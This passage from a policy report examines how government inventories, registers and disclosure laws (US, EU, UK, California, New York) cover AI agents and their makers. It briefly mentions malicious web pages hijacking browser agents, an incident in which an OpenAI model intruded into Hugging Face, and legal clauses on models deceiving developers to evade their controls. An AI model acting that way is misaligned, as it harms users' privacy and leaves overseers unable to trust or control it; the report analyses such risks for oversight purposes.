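The 85% is better evidence that agencies are breaking the rules than the 71%, which includes uses still in development, for which agencies don't yet have to answer. One agency may also explain much of the 71%, since the Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of the 445. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the department had published more about its safeguards a year earlier. The department may still be applying them, but the public can no longer check.

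Agencies also decide for themselves which uses are high-impact and therefore need the extra fields. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects. Agencies reported 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that they had decided were not. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across two years and found that 32 had lost their higher-risk label, including nine for law enforcement at the Justice Department, while eight had gained one.

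The Department of Health and Human Services has the largest inventory, with nearly 450 entries, and labels two of them high-impact. Veterans Affairs gives that label to 59% of its entries, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. A health department and a hospital system do different work, but the gap seems implausibly large.

Outside audits have found similar faults for years. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that five agencies gave complete information in their fiscal 2022 inventories and 15 gave incomplete or inaccurate data. In September 2026, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration told the agency to classify its high-impact uses better (FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026)).

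### What the entries on agents contain

Agents are within the scope of these inventories. The CIO Council's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* used a definition of AI that includes fully autonomous systems and those that run without human oversight. The 2024 inventories described only a handful of uses as agents, according to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*. The 2025 inventories have more, and at least one agency has used "Agentic AI" as a classification.

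| Agency | What the agent is for | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General Services Administration | Answering customers' questions about orders and opening cases when something is wrong with one | Pre-deployment |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Writing reports from large amounts of research, with OpenAI's Deep Research | Pilot |
| Health Resources and Services Administration | Helping to answer freedom-of-information requests | Pre-deployment |
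| National Institutes of Health | Answering staff questions about ethics policies | Pre-deployment |
| Internal Revenue Service | Finding security and compliance failures in cloud software | Pre-deployment |

FAS Vision Agentforce runs on Salesforce's commercial platform for building agents. The public table from GSA, the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing, describes the problem the agent is meant to solve and lists its topic, classification and stage. A supplier can learn from it that the agent will create cases automatically, but not whether an employee reviews them first or what else the agent can change.

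The entry for Deep Research is unusual in including a number, from an internal study that found 94% of prompts produced successful, high-quality reports. This figure measures usefulness, and without the study's criteria it's hard to know how a report with an invented citation would have scored.

The tax agency's entry comes closest to describing autonomy. It refers to "bounded decisions across L1–L3", with a person accountable at every level, according to FedScoop. These may not be the levels in the AI Agent Index, since L1 to L3 are also common names for tiers of technical support.

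The most consequential agent is probably one at the Administration for Children and Families. It uses Palantir software to extract information about parents from the notices that border officials send when they separate a child from a parent or guardian. The agency listed it as safety-impacting in 2024, but decided in 2025 that it was not high-impact because it is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and isn't a principal basis for decisions.

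That reasoning may be correct under OMB's definition. But staff use the output to spot missing information about separated families, so if the agent wrongly marks a notice as complete, they might not follow it up. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the margin for error in such work is "extremely low", and objected that the agency's justification is only two sentences long.

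The inventories' shortest entries may cover other agents without identifying them. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively, as long as none is high-impact. These uses include generating code, managing security controls and booking travel, all of which an agent can do. One such entry in the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) contains only "Y" for yes, the product name M365 Copilot, and a user count of 1–100. The Department of Labor lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for first drafts, but its entry doesn't show whether staff use a chatbot or an agent with access to their files.

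Agencies can also introduce agents between annual inventories. The Labor Department's public list has no entry described as an agent. In March 2026, two months after the publication deadline, the department announced an agent for its national contact centre, also built on Agentforce, that will record people's details and open formal cases (FedTech, 2026). This agent may not appear on the list until the next annual inventory.

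### A benefits office adds a payment tool

Suppose a benefits office builds an agent on a commercial platform. The agent reads claims, asks applicants for missing documents and drafts a decision for a caseworker to approve. Six months later the office connects a payment tool that lets the agent send small emergency payments by itself. The model and the platform are the same, but a mistake that a caseworker would have caught can now cost money or leave someone without it.

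| Register | Who files at the start? | Does the payment tool require an update? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU, once the rules apply | The office, probably as both provider and user | Yes, if it changes anything in the entry, and perhaps a new safety assessment too |
| US | The office, if it is federal | Not until the next annual inventory, in most cases |
| UK | The office, if it belongs to a central department | Yes, as a matter of policy, if the change is significant |
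| Netherlands | The office, if it chooses to | No legal duty |
| China | Whoever offers the service to the public, if the rules cover it at all | Only if the filed details change |

The EU's rules would require the most here. The AI Act treats systems that assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. If the platform's maker sells a general tool and the office repurposes it to assess eligibility, the office can become the legal provider. It would then take on all of a provider's duties, including registering the system. As a public body, it would also have to register its own use.

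The Act requires filers to keep their entries up to date. Adding payments could also count as a "substantial modification" and require a new assessment. That depends on whether the office planned for the change in its first assessment, so two offices with identical agents could have different duties.

In the United States, many benefits offices would file nothing, because the inventories cover only federal agencies and states run unemployment insurance and food assistance. A federal office would file, but it might argue at first that the principal basis for each decision is the caseworker's judgement rather than the agent's draft, and so skip the nine safety fields. It could no longer make that argument once the agent sends money on its own.

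But OMB only encourages agencies to update their public inventories during the year. The inventory also has no field for tools, so the clearest sign of the change might be a few extra words under "outputs", which someone comparing the two versions could easily miss.

A British department would have to describe human review in its record, so once it revises the entry, readers should be able to see that the caseworker's approval is no longer required. Municipalities run much of the social assistance system in the Netherlands, and an office that had never registered the agent would have no entry to correct.

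China's rules fit the example worst. They mainly cover services offered to the public, so they might apply because the agent writes to applicants, but not because it handles their claims. Companies must report changes to a filed algorithm's details within ten working days, much sooner than an annual inventory would record them. But the filings concern the algorithm and the content it produces, so if an agent gained a payment tool and still produced the same kind of content, the company would have nothing to report.

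None of the five would clearly require the platform's maker to report that its customers can switch on payments. The maker knows about this option before anyone else does, and every office that uses the platform has it.

### Models, individual agents and products

Three proposals would each register something different. McKernon and colleagues, in *AI Model Registries* (2024), want governments to keep national registries of the most advanced models. Developers would report a model's architecture, its size, the computing power and data used to train it, and possibly safety evaluations. Governments would enforce this mainly by forbidding other companies from using unregistered models, and secondarily through fines. They reason that a developer would lose its customers by failing to register, so regulators would rarely have to take action against developers.

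A model registry would be cheap to run because few companies train such models. It would also cover the models inside most prominent agents. But a model's entry would not change to reflect the benefits office's payment tool. A model registry is therefore a useful foundation for a register of agents, but it can't replace one.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues propose identifiers for individual instances of a system, such as one chat session, with information attached for anyone who deals with that instance. They compare this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 as well as the type. If an agent malfunctions, people could use its identifier to find out who is responsible for it and whom to contact to shut it down.

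In the example, the bank could check the agent's identifier before accepting a payment instruction. If the office had recorded that the agent may draft decisions but not pay anyone, the bank could refuse the payment, whereas an annual inventory could not stop it. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted where an agent can have a large effect, such as in financial transactions.

Giving each agent instance an identifier raises practical difficulties. There could be millions of instances a day, so only software could issue and check the identifiers, and someone has to vouch for the information attached to each one. An identifier that stays with an agent could reveal what its user is doing. Criminals who run their own agents won't request identifiers, so the system works only where banks, websites and other gatekeepers turn away agents without them. That could also shut out hobbyists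 whose agents are harmless.

Casper and colleagues proposed an official agent index, which would sit between the two. An official body could require developers to answer its questions, whereas answering was voluntary for the AI Agent Index.

The EU's two-part design would suit such an index. The maker would file one entry for the product, covering its tools, its least restrictive settings and its test results. A public body would file a short entry about its own use of the product, linked to the maker's entry and listing only what it had switched on. The office's second filing would then be a single line recording that payments were switched on and needed no approval. Fifty offices using the same platform would also no longer each have to describe it.

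### What compulsion buys

The strongest argument for compulsory registers is that outsiders can use even bad entries. Brookings could identify 32 downgraded uses only because agencies had to file two years in a row. FedScoop could ask why an agent handling family separations had lost its safety label only because the agency had disclosed the system and its label.

Making a register compulsory doesn't by itself produce complete entries. OMB told agencies exactly what to provide, but they left out required information for most deployed high-impact uses. A blank in a compulsory register is still more informative than "None found" in a voluntary catalogue, because it shows that someone failed to answer a required question, though not whether they did the work they were asked about.

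The cost of keeping entries current is a weaker objection to a register than it seems. If every one of the 3,611 American uses changed once a month and each update took half an hour, the updates would take about 21,700 hours a year, or the work of roughly 12 full-time employees across the whole government. Both rates are guesses, and testing an agent again after each change would cost far more than recording the change. But OMB is reasonable to call individual reports on every commercial tool "impracticable", because if every employee's assistant needed an entry, payment agents would be hard to find among the tools that summarize meetings.

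The burden would be heavier for small agencies. The 11 that reported in 2025 averaged five uses each, according to Brookings, and may have no AI specialist. Linked entries would help them most, since the maker would have written most of the text.

Confidentiality limits what some fields can disclose, because a precise list of an agent's permissions could help an attacker decide what to try. A public entry can still state that an agent sends payments without naming the bank interface, and regulators can hold the rest privately, as the EU plans to do for policing and migration. OMB's rule of withholding details rather than whole entries is a sensible default, but someone needs to enforce it. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told FedScoop that many fields in the health department's inventory are blank or marked as sensitive.

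Box-ticking is the most serious problem, and April 2026 shows how it happens. Agencies had until early that month to bring high-impact uses into line with OMB's minimum safeguards or end those uses. According to FedScoop, several agencies changed their inventories around the deadline. Some added detail, and some removed the high-impact label. Some of those removals may have been corrections, but an agency that can escape a duty by reclassifying a system has a reason to do so, and stricter duties make that reason stronger.

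Friedler suggests asking whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is easier to answer than whether it is a principal basis for the decision. For agents, permissions would provide a still clearer test. An agent's settings determine whether it can send a payment, close a claim or email an applicant without approval. An auditor can check them in a few minutes, and an agency can't change the answer without changing what the agent can do.

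## Do disclosure laws reach the makers of agents?

Disclosure laws cover only some of the companies that make agents. The EU and California now require safety disclosures from companies that train very large models, and New York will do so from January 2027. These laws generally don't require a company that builds an agent on someone else's model to publish safety results, and many of the emptiest entries in the Index are for agents from such companies.

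### Three laws about models

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied to new models since August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, explain each model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to comply. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk, but publish summaries only where that helps to manage the risk.

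California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds and much of the same wording.

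| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who has duties | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10^25 operations | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | As in California |
| What they publish | A summary of training data | A report on each new model; large developers also publish a safety framework | As in California |
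| What goes only to an authority | Technical documentation on request; under the Code, full safety reports | Large developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | As in California |
| Deadline after an incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
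| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In both states, a large developer reporting on a new model must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A smaller frontier developer must publish only seven basic facts, such as the model's release date and the languages it supports. The fines for missing reports and false statements apply only to large developers.

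New York is preparing to enforce its law. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026 (Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026)), and a week later the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). Illinois has a law, SB 315, that starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). These state laws could still face a federal challenge, because an executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)).

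### Where the duties stop

Both state laws require a developer to produce a new report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. They require no further report when the developer puts a model it has already reported on into a new browser, even though the model can now click on things it couldn't reach before. Large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

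The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model didn't materially contribute. A disaster caused entirely by an agent's faulty scaffolding would therefore fall outside these laws.

Most agent failures are also far too small to report. If a malicious web page tricked a browser agent into forwarding someone's private email, the developer would have no duty to tell either state. Even OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face would be a borderline case. It isn't known to have injured anyone, so it would probably have to qualify under a clause about models that deceive their own developer to get around the developer's controls. That clause excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and requires evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk, and lawyers could argue about both conditions. The EU's Code seems more likely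 to cover such a case, since it sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

Incident reports wouldn't help a catalogue much either. Both states exempt them from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information. These annual publications are due from January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange the confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help officials, but a cataloguer still couldn't match an incident to a product.

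### Three kinds of maker

| Maker | Example | Do the model laws apply? | What it can still leave unpublished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A frontier laboratory selling its own agent | OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | Yes, to the model | Tests of the assembled agent, sandboxing, most incidents |
| A smaller firm running a browser agent on a rented model | Perplexity's Comet is the nearest example | Not to the firm, if it only rents | All eight safety fields |
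| An enterprise platform whose customers build agents | HubSpot's Breeze | Not to the platform, if it only rents | All eight safety fields |

Frontier laboratories have to disclose the most. Their required summaries relate to three of the Index's eight safety fields: types of risk evaluated, internal evaluations and third-party testing. But the summaries only have to cover catastrophic risks from the model, and tests of a model alone don't normally count under the Index's annotation guide. So OpenAI could comply fully without publishing anything about how often a malicious web page takes over its agent.

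The state laws don't apply to a firm that rents its model from another company, however many users it has, because it hasn't trained one. Comet is an imperfect example because the Index's annotators weren't sure which models it uses. Lightly fine-tuning someone else's model probably wouldn't bring a firm under the state laws, which define a frontier developer partly by the computing power "the person has used". Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

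EU law does place one duty on such a firm. Article 50 of the AI Act requires the provider of a system that deals directly with people to design it so that they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty applies to the agent itself, and it matters because 21 of the 30 agents in the Index have no documented default for disclosing that they are AI. It doesn't require the firm to publish any tests, and it wouldn't settle Amazon's complaint about Comet, because it covers an agent's dealings with people, not with a shop's server.

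**The maker of an enterprise platform** can be a large company and still fall outside the state laws. HubSpot's revenue is well above $500 million, but its agent platform, Breeze, runs on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI has to report on the model and HubSpot doesn't have to report on the tools it adds. If a customer builds an agent for a high-risk purpose such as screening job applicants, the EU's separate rules for high-risk systems will eventually apply, but most customers' sales and support agents won't count as high-risk.

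The two least documented products in the Index, Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi, also show the limits of these laws. Manus launched on other companies' models. If Meta owned it, Meta's revenue would count towards the $500 million, but Manus's developer still wouldn't have trained a frontier model. Moonshot trains its own models, so its status under the laws depends on its computation and revenue, which outsiders can't easily check. If it is a smaller frontier developer, the seven facts it would have to publish wouldn't fill any of the Index's safety fields.

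A rough calculation suggests that many of the Index's 135 empty safety cells belong to agents whose makers these laws don't cover. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make ten of the 30 agents. Even if those ten had as many empty cells as the Index's totals allow, the other 20 would have at least 83. A few of the other companies, such as Microsoft, may also be frontier developers, but most of the rest named in the Index are known for building products on models they didn't train.

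Modest evidence links rules for AI models to greater openness. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's Code scored slightly higher for transparency than those that hadn't, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. But companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

### Pursuing a false statement

The other legal route starts from what a company has said. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026) explains that a practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. If a firm advertised that its shopping agent always asks before paying, and the agent sometimes didn't, the FTC could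 pursue the firm even if it had only ten employees and rented its model from another company.

This route works poorly when a catalogue entry is empty. An omission can be deceptive, but it is easier to challenge when it makes the company's other statements misleading. A developer that has never mentioned prompt injection has given the FTC much less to challenge than one that has advertised strong protection against it.

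The standard is also hard to apply to AI. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on companies that secretly steer their systems' answers for ideological reasons. In a comment, the digital-rights group EFF (2026) called the FTC's main measure, whether a system matches consumers' expectations, "ill-defined". The proposal isn't about safety claims, but the same difficulty would arise with them, because buyers may have no settled expectation of how often an agent should resist an attack.

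California and New York have narrower bans. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large frontier developers may not misstate whether they follow their safety frameworks. Both states exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith.

### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC opened an investigation in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. Ruberry (2026) notes in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House the day before.

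Two weeks later the FTC sent both companies civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. It asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials (Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Investigators could use these to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew, though the FTC hasn't said it is doing so. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

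On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, also reports that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

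The FTC hasn't announced any finding of wrongdoing. A deception case over the 2026 incidents could be difficult, because most of them involved research models that no customer was using. The FTC would probably need to show that a company had misled customers about its controls or its products. On the day the subpoenas went out, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

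### Do companies say less if they can be sued?

There are good reasons to expect disclosure laws to make companies publish less and word their commitments more vaguely. A company may have to defend any figure it publishes, and it avoids that risk by publishing nothing. Both state laws also provide for fines if a large developer doesn't follow its own framework, which makes a precise commitment riskier than a vague one. Google DeepMind's removal of the "2x" figure from its framework is consistent with this incentive, but there is no evidence that legal risk was the reason.

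Companies also withdraw information for other reasons. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the energy used and carbon emitted in training its model, but it did not do so in 2025, according to Wan and colleagues. Fear of a deception suit seems an unlikely reason for that change.

The state laws reduce the incentive to stay silent about safety for the companies they cover, because large developers can't choose to publish nothing. New York also requires a developer's framework to describe its approach "in detail", a phrase that California's law doesn't include. Companies that build agents on models they rent from others have the worst incentives, because they can get into trouble for what they say about safety but usually not for saying nothing.

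The FTC's inquiry could also make companies more cautious about outside assessors. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that the FTC plans to request information from METR, one such assessor. A developer might share less with an assessor if it expects a regulator to read the assessor's notes, though a company under investigation may want an independent witness.

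### Should agent makers have their own duty?

One argument for a disclosure law covering agent makers is that voluntary reporting leaves fields in the catalogues empty. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* concludes that such reporting appears insufficient and that "structured requirements may be needed". Because scaffolding can change how safely a model behaves, even a perfect report on the model can't replace a test of the product. Agent makers are also the only companies that know which tools and approval settings they ship.

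California's legislators left these companies out to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and acknowledged that such companies might need further legislation later. A start-up with five employees can't produce the kind of report OpenAI does. A law covering every agent would also have to define an agent, which is likely to be harder than setting a computation threshold. HubSpot could reasonably object that it can't test every agent its customers might build. Forms can also produce very little information, as the American inventories show.

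These objections are strong against a duty to test every agent thoroughly, but weaker against a duty to disclose a few facts. A law could apply only to agents that have more than a certain number of users and can spend money, send messages or run code without approval. Their makers would have to state the agent's tools, its default and loosest approval settings, and whether anyone had tested the assembled product. A platform would be responsible for its ready-made agents and the settings it offers, but not for everything its customers build.

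Existing proposals wouldn't obviously extend disclosure laws to the makers of agents. Wan and colleagues mention the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in Congress that drew on the first edition of their index, but judging by its title, it too seems to be about models. New York's new AI office can consider additional publication requirements, and the governor has suggested that the state could require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office could perhaps ask OpenAI for a separate report on each agent, but it probably couldn't ask HubSpot for one without a change in the law, because its powers come from an act about frontier models.

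A narrow disclosure duty should let a company answer "not tested". If a company falsely answered "tested", the FTC could pursue that specific claim about its product as deceptive.
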